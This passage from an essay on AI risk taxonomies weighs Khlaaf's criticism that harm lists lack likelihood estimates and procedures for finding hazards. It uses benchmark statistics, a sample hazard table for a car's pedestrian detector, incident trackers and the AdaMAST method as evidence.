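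None of these schemes estimates how likely a risk is. Khlaaf argues that attempts to list every possible harm from machine learning don't show how likely the harms are, how they apply to a particular system, or what their consequences would be. These lists also give no procedure for finding the harms. A hospital that reads "unequal performance across groups" in such a list still doesn't know whether its skin cancer classifier has the problem, which patients it affects, or how to check.

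She makes a similar criticism of an earlier hazard analysis she helped to write, which covered language models that generate code. It listed sources of hazards such as application, system design and legal oversight, and she now considers these too general for finding hazards systematically.

Research on safety benchmarks gives the objection some support. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed tested only for predefined, known risks. Another 33 tested for new forms of anticipated risks, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 34% of the benchmarks specified which risks they left out. Lists may not have caused this focus on known risks, since predefined risks are also easier to test, but a team that works through a list could easily assume it covers every risk.

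Risk lists do not seem to need likelihood estimates, because they are meant for identifying risks, and estimating likelihood comes later. Tan and colleagues recommend tracing how first-order risks lead to second-order ones before using conventional methods to quantify them. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The SEI taxonomy contains no probabilities either, and managers still learned about risks from it.

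The reply is weaker on finding harms, because the SEI supplemented its 64 attributes with questions, follow-ups and rules about who should take part. Tan and colleagues' 35 factors could become such questions, for example "Who can be affected without agreeing to it?" But somebody would have to write them and test whether teams that use them find more hazards than teams that don't. None of the works that propose these lists reports such a test.

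Khlaaf's own method, which looks for hazards in combinations of categories, supplies more of the procedure. For each hazard, assessors record a trigger, the people involved, the possible effects and a risk rating. One of her examples is mental distress among people who label hateful material about their own gender identity. For the car maker, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
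| Hazard | the training images include too few wheelchair users |
| Trigger | a wheelchair user crosses at dusk between parked vans |
| Application | automotive and transportation |
| Protected characteristic | disability |
| Potential effect | the detector misses the person and the car does not brake |
| Mitigation | collect more images and set a separate limit on the miss rate |

An engineer can act on this entry much more easily than on the word "discrimination". But her method also relies on lists of categories, and she leaves how to determine likelihood out of scope. Her objection about missing probabilities therefore applies to her own framework until someone adds them. Her stronger point is that a category becomes useful only when someone connects it to a particular system and situation.

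Records of real incidents can help make that connection. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) labels incidents with the methods a system used and the technical causes of its failure, so that developers can look up what went wrong in similar systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now has a tracker that classifies reported incidents by severity, among other things, and an expert survey on which risks will cause the most severe harm. Both can help a company decide what to examine first, but they don't give a failure rate for its product, because reports rarely include how often similar systems worked without trouble.

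Developers can also build a taxonomy from the system itself. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, a method that generates one from records of a single AI system's runs. It groups failures by whether the remedy is to repair the software around the agents, change an agent's role, or supply knowledge about the task. This makes the categories specific and shows developers where to intervene. But the records contain only failures that have already happened. That is acceptable for an agent that writes code in a test environment, where a failed run does little harm. The car maker would have to produce its failures in a simulator, and somebody would still have to think of including a wheelchair user.
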